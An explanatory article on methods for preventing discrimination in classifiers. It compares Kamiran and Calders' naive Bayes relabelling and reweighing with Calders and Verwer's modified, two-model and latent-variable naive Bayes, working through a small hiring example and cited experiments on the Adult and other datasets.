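# Changing Training Data to Prevent Discrimination in Classifiers: Naive Bayes Relabelling and Optimised Pre-Processing Compared

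## What does it mean for a classifier to discriminate, and where can it be corrected?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into "approve" and "refuse", using a rule derived from past cases. If the past cases are decisions that people made with a bias against women or an ethnic minority, the rule tends to repeat that bias. Research on preventing this, called discrimination-aware or fair classification, took shape in the late 2000s. Between 2009 and 2012, Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Sicco Verwer developed some of its early methods around naive Bayes, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. In 2017, Flavio Calmon and colleagues at IBM proposed optimised pre-processing, which uses mathematical optimisation to choose how to alter the data before fitting a classifier to it.

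### From past decisions to training data

The past cases, or training data, usually form a table with one row per person. Most columns hold attributes, such as age, education or occupation, and one holds the label, the recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source toolkit, calls a label favourable if the outcome benefits the person, such as getting a loan, getting a job or not being arrested. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the decision should not depend. Its values define the groups to compare. Which attributes count as protected varies with the application.

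Labels can be biased even if nobody falsifies a record. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. The bureau labels a past match a success if the company hired the applicant. If companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts, the labels reflect that preference as well as the applicants' suitability, and a model fitted to them will reproduce both. The paper also describes a bank whose labels may be perfectly correct, but which cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. If family support varies with ethnicity, using ethnicity improves the bank's predictions but is still illegal.

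In an invented example, an employer's files cover 50 men and 50 women who applied for jobs. The employer hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women, so the hiring rates are 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women.

### How naive Bayes works

Suppose the same files also show who holds a technical degree:

| Applicants | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 20 | 10 |
| Men without | 10 | 10 |
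| Women with a degree | 4 | 8 |
| Women without | 6 | 32 |

Naive Bayes begins with the overall rate of each label. Here 40 of 100 applicants got a job, so "hired" starts at 0.4 and "not hired" at 0.6. It then takes each attribute separately and counts how common each value is among people with a given label. Women make up 10 of the 40 hired applicants (0.25) and 40 of the 60 rejected ones (0.67). Degree holders make up 24 of the 40 hired (0.6) and 18 of the 60 rejected (0.3). To score a new applicant, the program multiplies the starting rate by the figure for each of the applicant's attribute values. For a woman with a degree:

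- hired: 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.06
- not hired: 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.12

Dividing 0.06 by the sum of the two gives a probability of one third that the label is "hired". For a man with a degree the products are 0.18 and 0.06, and the probability is 0.75. In general, for attribute values x₁ to xₘ,

P(label | x₁, …, xₘ) is proportional to P(label) × P(x₁ | label) × … × P(xₘ | label).

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, among people with the same label, the attributes are unrelated to one another. This is false even in this small table, where two thirds of the hired men have a degree, compared with four in ten of the hired women. But the assumption reduces the whole model to counts that a person can read and edit, which is a large part of why early work on discrimination used it.

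A classifier normally turns probabilities into decisions by applying a cut-off at one half. Men without a degree score 0.46 and women without one score 0.13, so only the 30 men with degrees clear the cut-off. The classifier would hire 60% of the men and none of the women, a wider difference than in the employer's own decisions. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, identify this step as one reason why a model can look fair in its probabilities but be unfair in its decisions.

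### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing the column for sex, the obvious remedy, does not remove the discrimination. In the example, naive Bayes then uses only the degree. It gives degree holders a 0.57 probability of being hired and everyone else 0.28, so it hires all 42 degree holders, 30 men and 12 women. The hiring rates are now 0.6 for men and 0.24 for women. Women do better than under the classifier that used sex, but the difference of 0.36 is nearly as large as the 0.4 in the employer's files.

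Researchers call this the redlining effect. The term comes from the United States, where banks used colour-coded maps to mark the areas in which they would not invest (Caton and Haas, 2020, *Fairness in Machine Learning*). A bank that refused mortgages by postal code could discriminate by race without asking about it. Attributes that stand in for a protected one are known as proxies. Caton and Haas's examples include occupation, income and working hours for sex, and postal code for race.

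Kamiran and Calders measured the effect on four real datasets. They fitted a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, once with the protected attribute and once without, and compared the groups' rates of positive predictions:

| Dataset | Difference with the attribute (points) | Difference without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US census income (Adult) | 16.48 | 16.65 |
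| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deleting the sensitive attribute halved the difference in the Dutch data but barely changed it in the other three datasets. In the US census data, a classifier could still infer sex from a column that records whether a person is a "husband" or a "wife". Deleting such proxies as well reduces the difference further, but it also lowers accuracy, because a proxy such as occupation usually carries legitimate information too.

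Even a column that no one considers sensitive can be a proxy. Kamishima and colleagues cite an advertising system that hinted at arrest records more often when people searched for first names common among people of African descent. The system was maximising clicks and did not deliberately use race. Some laws cover proxies. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which Kamiran and Calders quote, also covers unfavourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally belongs to one sex, so an employer could not rely on having removed the sex column as a defence. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, add that removing the sensitive attribute may conceal indirect discrimination.

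### Demographic parity and its rivals

Both lines of work aim mainly at demographic parity, where each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate. Two numbers measure how far a set of decisions is from parity. The parity gap is the favoured group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's rate, here 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The parity ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the favoured group's rate, here 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. At parity, the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1. Either number can describe the employer's past decisions or a classifier's predictions.

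The difference between two groups' acceptance rates and the ratio of those rates can give different impressions of the same case. If a firm accepts 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference, partly because it matches the difference in proportions that statisticians test for, but they grant that one could argue for the ratio in much the same way. American employment practice uses the ratio. Under the four-fifths or 80% rule, which appears in the 2010 and 2024 editions of the Code of Federal Regulations, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the earlier example would have had to hire 24 women to meet that threshold. The official position may soon change. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw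 Disparate Impact Guidance*, by October 2026 the US employment regulator had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

Demographic parity ignores whether decisions are correct. Competing definitions require equal error rates, so that each group receives the favourable outcome equally often among people who deserve it, and equally often among people who do not. The best-known example is COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) report in *Through the Data Management Lens* that its accuracy was similar for black and white defendants, at 67% and 69%. However, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated "high risk", while white reoffenders were wrongly rated "low risk" almost twice as often as black reoffenders.

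The choice of definition depends a good deal on whether one trusts the labels. A classifier that matched every label in the employer's files would make no errors for men or women, so its error rates would be equal, but the gap would still be 0.4. According to Kamishima and colleagues, demographic parity allows for unfair training labels, whereas definitions based on error rates rest on the assumption that the labels are fair. Parity is therefore the more natural target for someone correcting records of biased decisions.

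One of its own weaknesses is that groups may differ in something relevant to the decision. In US census records from 1994, men worked 42 hours a week on average and women 36, which may explain part of the difference in their incomes. Calmon and colleagues note that one could compare rates within segments of people who have, say, the same education, as long as each segment is large enough for sound statistics.

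Parity also permits arbitrary treatment of individuals. The employer could reach it by hiring 20 more women chosen at random, so two women with identical files could get different decisions. Individual fairness requires that similar people be treated similarly whatever their group, so someone must define "similar" for each case. Calmon and colleagues aim first for parity between groups, then address individual treatment by limiting how much each record may change. No method can satisfy every common definition of fairness, because several of them provably conflict.

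### Three places to intervene

Corrections fall into three classes according to where they act. Pre-processing corrects the training data. In the hiring example, relabelling could change a few selected labels so that the groups' hiring rates match. Reweighing could instead leave the records unchanged and give more weight to hired women and rejected men. In-processing corrects the learning algorithm, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity it minimises. Post-processing corrects the finished model's decisions, for instance by lowering the cut-off for women.

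The classification is still in use. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), for example, puts both relabelling and weighting under pre-processing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once. The categories can overlap. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) cites Calders and Verwer's 2010 naive Bayes classifiers under both in-processing and post-processing.

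In practice the choice often depends on access. According to Bellamy and colleagues, someone who may modify the training data can use pre-processing, someone who may change the learning procedure can use in-processing, and someone who has only a finished model and cannot see inside it can use only post-processing.

Correcting the data appeals to people who do not control the model. A statistical office or an employment bureau may give its records to outsiders who will train their own classifiers. It cannot supervise their algorithms, but it can correct the data before releasing it. Calmon and colleagues make this argument for their own method, calling pre-processing the most flexible option because it does not depend on the modelling algorithm and fits into existing ways of publishing data. Recipients can also keep using standard software.

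The drawback of correcting the data is that it gives no control over what the model does next. Kamiran and Calders reason that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is likely to make less discriminatory predictions, but this is not guaranteed and needs to be tested in each case. Changing people's records is also intrusive, and Caton and Haas warn that it may have legal implications.

### Accuracy, AUC and the usual test data

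Accuracy is the share of cases where the classifier's output matches the recorded label. In the hiring example, naive Bayes matches the employer's decision for 70 of 100 applicants when it uses both attributes, and for 66 when it leaves out sex. Rejecting everyone would match 60 of the decisions, which shows why accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy matters when the recorded labels are biased.

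AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a classifier's scores rank people, before any cut-off is applied. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the favourable label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The hiring classifier has an AUC of about 0.75 when it uses sex and 0.65 when it does not. Both figures come from the same records that supplied the counts, whereas proper experiments test on separate records.

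Three datasets recur in those experiments. One of them, Adult, holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and its label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than that, a parity gap that Kamiran and Calders put at 19.45 percentage points.

The COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled to examine the courts' risk scores, has 7,214 records of defendants. Its label is whether the person reoffended within two years, so the favourable outcome is a prediction of no new offence. Race is a common choice of protected attribute.

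German Credit consists of 1,000 loan applicants, each labelled a good or bad credit risk, with age or sex as the protected attribute. Results on this dataset are unstable because it is small. Bellamy and colleagues found substantially higher uncertainty on it when they repeated their tests over 25 random splits of the data.

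## How does relabelling with a naive Bayes ranking work?

In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Kamiran and Calders introduced relabelling, which changes selected training labels until the groups' rates match. They called it "massaging" and tested it on a credit approval dataset. They used naive Bayes twice, first to choose which labels to change and then to learn from the changed data. In their 2011 paper, they separated the two tasks, so that any model that ranks people can choose the labels and any classifier can learn from the result.

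### From a ranking to new labels

Applied to the hiring example, the method has five steps:

1. Fit naive Bayes to the employer's biased files and score every applicant's probability of being hired.
2. List the rejected women from the highest score down, and the hired men from the lowest score up.
3. Calculate the number of swaps, M, that closes the parity gap.
4. Change the first M women on their list to "hired" and the first M men on theirs to "not hired".
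5. Train a classifier on the changed files.

Here M is 10. Women with a degree score 0.33 and women without one score 0.13, so the first ten rejected women are the eight with degrees and two of the 32 without. The program has to pick those two arbitrarily, because all 32 have the same score. Among the hired men, the ten without degrees (0.46) come before the twenty with degrees (0.75), so those ten lose their "hired" label.

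| Applicants | Total | Hired before | Hired after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Men without | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Women with a degree | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Women without | 38 | 6 | 8 |

Both groups now have 20 hires out of 50, a rate of 0.4. Real data have more attributes and fewer ties.

The ranking comes from a first classifier trained on biased decisions. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (2013), Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy accept that this classifier may discriminate and would be unacceptable as a final product, but they still find its ranking useful. Ranking women and men separately removes part of the bias. In naive Bayes, being a woman multiplies the odds of being hired by the same factor for every woman, so it cannot affect the order among women. Bias that works through other attributes, such as a penalty for career breaks, can still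 distort that order.

### How many swaps, and why in pairs

Suppose the favoured group has F members, the disadvantaged group D, and the whole dataset N. Each swap takes one favourable label from the first group and gives one to the second. After M swaps the favoured group's rate has fallen by M/F and the other group's has risen by M/D, so

new gap = gap − M/F − M/D = gap − M × N / (F × D).

Setting the new gap to zero gives

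M = gap × F × D / N.

For the employer, M is 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a very small gap in the other direction. In the Adult census data, with 32,650 men, 16,192 women and a gap of 19.45 points, the formula gives about 2,100 swaps, which change about 4,200 labels, or nearly 9% of the records.

Because the swaps come in pairs, the overall hiring rate stays at 40%. Kamiran and Calders want this because favourable decisions often use up a limited resource, such as a bank's loan funds or a university's places. They prove that no other method can close the gap with fewer label changes while keeping the overall rate fixed.

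If the overall rate could change, fewer edits might be enough, because one could relabel only the smaller group, where each edit shifts that group's rate by more. In Adult, this would mean relabelling about 3,150 women as high earners and leaving the men's labels unchanged. The data would then contain that many more high earners, and a classifier trained on it would tend to predict high incomes too often.

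### Why borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders relabel people near the boundary between acceptance and rejection mainly to protect accuracy. The ranking model's predictions are least certain there, so changing those labels should do the least damage to what a classifier can learn. Kamiran and Calders tested a related idea on Adult by altering a classifier's predictions instead of its training labels. When they altered predictions at random within each group, accuracy fell linearly as the gap narrowed. Starting with the least certain predictions narrowed the gap by the same amount with considerably less loss of accuracy.

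Another reason to relabel borderline cases is that discrimination may affect them most. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) model a decision-maker who scores each candidate fairly, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. With a threshold of 70 and a bias of 5, a man who scores 66 gets in and a woman who scores 74 does not, but a woman who scores 90 still gets in and a man who scores 40 still fails. Bias of this kind reverses only decisions near the threshold. They note that this agrees with experimental findings on discrimination in practice. If the model is right, the borderline labels are also the ones most likely to be wrong. The model would fit badly where an employer refused to consider women at all, since strong candidates would then lose out as well.

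### When something else explains part of the gap

Ordinary relabelling treats the entire gap as bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues show the risk with an invented university that has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Of the women, 800 apply for medicine, which is harder to enter, while 800 of the men apply for computer science. Both programmes favour men:

| Programme | Women accepted | Men accepted | Midpoint |
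|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | 35% | 45% | 40% |

Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 points. If each programme accepted both sexes at the midpoint between its current rates for women and men, 24% of women and 36% of men would get in. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and bias accounts for the other 10.

Ordinary relabelling would change 110 labels in each group, according to the swap formula, and bring both rates to 30%. Women would then have better chances than equally qualified men in the same programme. The paper's alternative, local relabelling, brings the men's and women's rates within each programme to their midpoint. It changes 50 labels in each group and leaves the explained 12-point difference in place.

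In tests on the Adult dataset, the authors found that ordinary relabelling put men at a disadvantage if one accepts marital status as a legitimate explanation for income differences. Working hours and age had the same effect, but smaller. The result depends heavily on which explanations one accepts, and the authors leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field. Waller and colleagues ask who those experts should be, since the experts' choice of attributes could reintroduce human bias.

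### Two ways to leave the labels alone

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed reweighing in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). Each record's weight depends on the person's group s and label y:

W(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were statistically independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have them. Hired women, for example, would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the employer's files under independence but make up only 10%, so each counts double.

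| Applicants | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is 0.4 for both sexes. Reweighing needs no ranking model. It suits naive Bayes and other methods based on counts, because the program can add up weights instead of counting people.

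For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders build a new dataset whose four categories have the sizes in the last column of the table. Uniform sampling draws records at random within each category, with replacement. Preferential sampling uses a ranking model, as relabelling does, and makes its changes near the boundary. In the hiring example, it drops the ten lowest-scoring hired men and the ten highest-scoring rejected women, then duplicates the ten highest-scoring rejected men and all ten hired women. No record in the new dataset has a false label, but the dataset omits twenty people and includes another twenty twice.

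Waller and colleagues point out that all of these methods were designed for a single protected attribute with two values. According to Kamiran and colleagues, correcting for sex may create a new gap between age groups.

### What the experiments found

Kamiran and Calders (2011) ran experiments on three datasets. The first was Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. The second was the Dutch census of 2001, which had 60,420 records after they removed minors, people with unknown occupations and people in some mid-level professions. They predicted whether someone had a prestigious occupation, again with sex as the protected attribute. The third, Communities and Crimes, describes 1,994 American communities instead of individuals. Kamiran and Calders split the communities into two groups by the size of their black population and predicted whether each community had a high rate of violent crime.

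They compared five corrections: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and relabelling with either a naive Bayes ranking or a nearest-neighbour ranking, which is based on the labels of the seven most similar people in the training data. After each correction, they trained five classifiers (naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour models using one, three and seven neighbours), giving 25 combinations. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every record has been tested. They corrected only the training portions, so accuracy measures agreement with the original, possibly biased labels.

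On Adult, preferential sampling reduced the decision tree's parity gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost nearly a fifth of its advantage over that trivial rule. With the seven-neighbour classifier, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11, with a loss of accuracy that the authors call modest.

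Relabelling and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of low gap and high accuracy on the Adult dataset. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse. On the other two datasets, the corrections also reduced large gaps considerably with little loss of accuracy.

Kamiran and Calders also compared their best results on Adult with two methods that build the correction into a particular classifier. Among results with gaps below four points, theirs were clearly more accurate than the naive Bayes classifiers that Calders and Verwer published in 2010, and about as accurate as a specially designed decision tree. The comparison with naive Bayes slightly favours pre-processing, because Kamiran and Calders could choose from 25 combinations. Some of these used decision trees, which predict Adult better than naive Bayes even without correction. Still, being able to choose a better classifier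 is a real advantage of correcting the data.

The choice of final classifier affected how much of the correction carried over to the predictions. Kamiran and Calders relabelled the Adult dataset with a naive Bayes ranking, then trained nearest-neighbour classifiers that used between 1 and 19 neighbours. Both the gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, although the gap stayed below four points and the accuracy between about 80% and 82%. A plausible reason is that a classifier with one neighbour copies each changed label directly, whereas with 19 neighbours the unchanged labels can outvote it. They recommend unstable classifiers, which react strongly to small changes in the data, for users who care most about a small gap, and stable ones such as naive Bayes for users who put accuracy first.

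### Why equal labels can still give unequal predictions

The hiring example shows that correcting the training labels may not correct the new model's decisions. In the relabelled files, women make up half of the hired applicants and half of the rejected ones, so sex has no effect on the new model's predictions. But degree holders now make up 80% of the hired and only 17% of the rejected, compared with 60% and 30% before. The new model gives anyone with a degree a 0.76 probability of being hired and anyone without one 0.14. It therefore hires only the 42 degree holders, as naive Bayes did without the sex column, and the gap is again 0.36.

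Kamishima and colleagues identify two causes of such failures, and both apply here. One is model bias, which means that the model cannot represent the data accurately. The labels give both sexes a hiring rate of 0.4, but the model's probabilities average 0.51 for men and 0.29 for women because naive Bayes does not account for how sex and degree combine. The other cause is the cut-off at one half, which again widens the difference, from 0.22 to 0.36.

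Reweighing does not solve this problem. Naive Bayes trained on the reweighed files also hires all 42 degree holders, though narrowly, with a score of 0.504. A decision tree that split the same files by both sex and degree would hire only the 12 women with degrees, because the rejected men with degrees now have a total weight of 15, compared with 13.3 for those hired. The same reweighed data can therefore produce a large gap in favour of either sex, depending on the classifier.

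An example with only two attributes exaggerates the danger, and the gaps in the Adult experiments were much smaller. Users still need to measure the gap again after training.

### Does relabelling falsify the record?

In the example, relabelling changes the records of ten men who got jobs to show that they did not. Boswell and Prakash (2020), in *On the Fairness of 'Fake' Data in Legal AI*, object to this kind of editing when the records are court cases. In common-law countries, a decided case can normally be changed only through an appeal. They imagine a man called Plato, who belongs to no protected group and whose case resembles several that ended favourably. Relabelling changes those outcomes to unfavourable ones, and a system trained on them then decides against Plato. Like cases are no longer treated alike, and it is hard to tell whether the decision was based on the original or the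 altered data. Boswell and Prakash prefer to penalise the learning algorithm for using protected attributes, or to correct its output openly.

Kamiran and Calders concede that relabelling is "rather intrusive". They keep the number of changes to a minimum, and they offer reweighing to people who do not want to alter any labels. Reweighing answers the charge of falsification but does little to help Plato, because when each hired man has a weight of two thirds and each hired woman a weight of two, a later male applicant may still lose a job that he would have got under the old weights. The same is true of any method that equalises the groups' rates without adding places, including those Boswell and Prakash recommend.

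The objection is strongest in court, where past decisions bind later ones. An employer's past decisions have no such authority, and they are corrected because some were probably unfair. But relabelling cannot show which ones. It picked the ten men because of their low scores, without evidence that the employer had favoured them personally. An organisation that publishes relabelled data should therefore mark the changed labels, so that no one mistakes them for facts about individuals.

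Some later methods give more weight to consistency between similar people when choosing which labels to change. In 2011, Binh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed looking for people whom a decision-maker had treated differently from similar members of the other group, and changing labels until all were consistent. Kamiran and Calders thought this would probably be more desirable legally, but were unsure whether a classifier trained on the relabelled data would be free of discrimination. *iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2022) limits how often similar people may have different labels and looks for the fewest changes that meet this limit. It is designed for individual fairness rather than equal rates between groups. *GFLC* (2025) also takes into account how much each possible change would raise or lower the demographic parity ratio.

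Another approach leaves the labels as they are and describes the bias separately. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state an assumption, for instance that lenders wrongly reject 10% of the creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A neural network then predicts who is really creditworthy, a small logic program converts its predictions into the biased decisions that lenders would have made, and training compares those with the actual records. The user has to get the 10% from knowledge of the field or from a sample that has both biased and unbiased labels. If the program learns that figure along with the classifier, several different answers fit the data equally well, and some may be biased.

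## How do the three naive Bayes classifiers of 2010 work, and do they change the data?

A classifier trained on relabelled data can still treat groups unequally. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), Calders and Verwer left the training data unchanged and changed the fitted model instead. They proposed modified naive Bayes, two naive Bayes and a latent-variable model. The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2020 (TU Delft, *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*).

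### Modified naive Bayes

In ordinary naive Bayes, the effect of sex comes down to four counts. To score a woman as "hired", the program multiplies the overall hiring rate (0.4) by the share of women among the hired (0.25). The product, 0.1, is simply the share of all records that belong to hired women, 10 out of 100. The program could therefore start from these counts:

| | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
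| Men | 30 | 20 |
| Women | 10 | 40 |

A woman with a degree scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 for "hired" and 40 × 0.3 = 12 for "not hired", which gives the same probability of one third as before. In general, with N(y, s) for the number of people in group s with label y,

P(y | x₁, …, xₘ, s) is proportional to N(y, s) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₘ | y).

Modified naive Bayes adjusts the four counts until the predicted parity gap closes. It leaves the other figures unchanged, such as the percentage of hired people who have a degree (60%).

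### The count-adjustment loop

The adjustment proceeds in small steps. In the version that Kamishima and colleagues set out, applied to the hiring example, the program does the following:

1. Classify everyone in the training data with the current model and calculate the parity gap in the predictions.
2. Stop if the gap is zero or negative.
3. Count the people whom the model would hire.
4. If there are fewer than the 40 whom the employer hired, add 1% of the number of rejected men to the count of hired women, and subtract the same amount from the count of rejected women.
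5. Otherwise, add 1% of the number of hired women to the count of rejected men, and subtract the same amount from the count of hired men.
6. If any count is now negative, undo the last change and stop.
7. Recalculate the model and the gap, and return to step 2.

The 1% comes from the original paper. Kamishima and colleagues added step 6 after finding that the original loop sometimes failed to stop (*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012).

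At the start, the model would hire only the 30 men with degrees. The gap is 0.6 and 30 is fewer than 40, so step 4 applies. It uses one per cent of the 20 rejected men, which is 0.2. The count of hired women rises by this amount from 10 to 10.2, and the count of rejected women falls from 40 to 39.8, so the total number of women stays at 50. Nobody's predicted outcome has changed yet, so the next pass makes the same adjustment.

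| Passes completed | Count of hired women | Count of hired men | People the model would hire | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 men | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 30 | 30 men | 0.6 |
| 34 | 16.8 | 30 | 30 men, 12 women | 0.36 |
| 114 | 16.8 | 16.56 | 12 women | −0.24 |

After 34 passes, women with degrees clear the cut-off. The model would now hire 42 people, which is more than 40, so the program switches to step 5 and lowers the men's count by 0.168 at a time. Eighty passes later, all 30 men with degrees drop below the cut-off at once. The gap becomes negative and the loop stops.

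This is a bad result, since the model hires 12 people instead of 40 and none of them are men. It happens because the example is so small. With only one attribute besides sex, large groups of people have identical scores and cross the cut-off together. Real datasets contain thousands of combinations of attribute values, so people cross a few at a time and the loop can stop with the gap close to zero. The example also shows a limitation that Kamishima and colleagues point out. The loop uses the total number of positive predictions to decide whose count to change, but the stopping rule depends only on the gap, so the final total is not guaranteed to be right.

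### Why the total matters

A classifier can reduce its parity gap by giving fewer people the favourable outcome. If it rejects everyone, the gap is zero. Verwer and Calders show a milder case in their chapter of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (Custers, Calders and colleagues). They trained ordinary naive Bayes on the Adult data and applied it to 16,281 new records. The gap between men's and women's rates of high income was 0.19 in the records but only 0.14 in the predictions, an apparent improvement that came from predicting high income for fewer people.

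However, the model had predicted a high income for 15% of people, whereas 24% had one. When Verwer and Calders lowered the cut-off until the model also reached 24%, the gap rose to 0.23. At that cut-off, the model wrongly predicted a low income for 54% of high-income women and 32% of high-income men. Comparing gaps is therefore fair only when the overall rates are similar. The comparison with the employer's total in step 4 is meant to stop the loop from closing the gap mainly by rejecting men.

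### A new starting rate is a new cut-off

Raising the count of hired women raises their starting rate, the probability of being hired that the model assigns to a woman before it uses her other attributes. Kamishima and colleagues use a theorem from Charles Elkan's work on classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others to show that changing the count is equivalent to lowering the cut-off for women without changing the model.

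The argument is short. Naive Bayes multiplies a group's starting odds by a factor that depends on the person's other attributes. The person gets the favourable outcome if the resulting odds are above 1, that is, if the probability is above one half. If the starting odds double, everyone's final odds double too, so the people who now clear the cut-off are exactly those whose odds were above one half before. In terms of probabilities, changing a group's starting rate from b to b′ has the same effect as moving its cut-off from one half to

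τ = b(1 − b′) / (b + b′ − 2bb′).

In the hiring example, the loop raised the women's starting rate from 0.2 to 16.8 / 50 = 0.336, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.331 in the original model. Women with degrees score 0.333 in that model, so they just pass. It lowered the men's starting rate from 0.6 to 0.331, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.752, so men with degrees, who score 0.75, just fail.

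Modified naive Bayes therefore never changes the order of people within a group. It only moves the cut-off between acceptance and rejection, and someone with access to the scores could find suitable cut-offs directly. Verwer and Calders describe the method this way in their later chapter, where women need a lower score than men for a positive label.

They also acknowledge that all three methods are a type of positive discrimination, because some people get a negative label when an ordinary classifier would have given them a positive one. They advise care because several countries prohibit this. They still consider it a lesser evil than applying a classifier that may discriminate, because data mining cannot identify the true cause of a past decision, and so cannot remove discrimination without assuming how equal the groups should be.

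### Two naive Bayes

Two naive Bayes fits one model to the men's records and another to the women's, then applies the same loop to the same four counts. The difference lies in the figures for the other attributes, which now depend on sex as well as on the label:

P(y | x₁, …, xₘ, s) is proportional to N(y, s) × P(x₁ | y, s) × … × P(xₘ | y, s).

In the employer's files, 67% of the hired men and 40% of the hired women have a degree. Ordinary and modified naive Bayes use the pooled figure of 60% for both. With separate figures, a man's probability of being hired falls from 0.75 to 0.67 if he has a degree and rises from 0.46 to exactly 0.5 if he doesn't. A woman's stays at 0.33 with a degree and rises from 0.13 to 0.16 without one. If selection requires a probability above 0.5, the model again selects the 30 men with degrees, and the first pass of the loop is the same as in the worked example.

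Separate models deal better with proxies. In the pooled model for Adult, the adjustment to the four counts also has to compensate for proxies such as "husband" and "wife". In a model fitted only to men, "husband" can only separate married men from single ones. However, each estimate uses fewer records. In the hiring example, the program uses ten people to estimate how common degrees are among hired women.

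### The latent-variable model

The latent-variable model is meant to recover the labels a fair decision-maker would have recorded. It adds a hidden (latent) label for whether each applicant deserved the job. The model assumes that this hidden label is independent of sex, and that the employer's bias turned it into the recorded label in a way that depended on sex. The attributes then help predict the hidden label. According to Kamiran and colleagues, the program looks for the most probable model that could have produced the data, assuming that discrimination took place, and can then filter out the effect of that discrimination.

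Nobody observed the hidden labels, so the program cannot count them. It uses expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with missing values, which alternates between two steps:

- **Expectation:** Treat the model's current figures as correct, and calculate for each record the probability that the hidden label is favourable.
- **Maximisation:** Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate the model's figures. A person with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a deserving applicant and 0.2 of an undeserving one.

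Each round makes the recorded data at least as probable under the model as before, and the program stops when the figures settle.

The hiring example shows the steps in simplified form. Suppose the employer's bias only ever helped men and harmed women, and 40% of each sex deserved a job. Then all ten hired women deserved their jobs, and all 20 rejected men deserved to be rejected. Of the 30 hired men, 20 deserved the job and ten did not. Of the 40 rejected women, ten deserved a job. The program has to estimate which men were wrongly hired and which women were wrongly rejected.

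It can start with the degree rates from ordinary naive Bayes, 60% among deserving applicants and 30% among the rest. For a hired man with a degree, the chance of being deserving and having a degree is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A third of the undeserving men were hired, so the chance of being undeserving, hired and having a degree is 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability that he deserved the job is therefore 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. The first expectation step gives these results for the doubtful cases:

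| Applicants | Records | Probability of deserving the job |
|---|---|---|
| Hired men with a degree | 20 | 0.80 |
| Hired men without | 10 | 0.53 |
| Rejected women with a degree | 8 | 0.40 |
| Rejected women without | 32 | 0.16 |

The maximisation step adds these probabilities to the ten hired women, giving 39.7 deserving applicants, 23.2 of them with degrees. The share with degrees falls from 60% to 58% among the deserving and rises from 30% to 31% among the others. After several more rounds, the two shares settle at about 57% and 32%.

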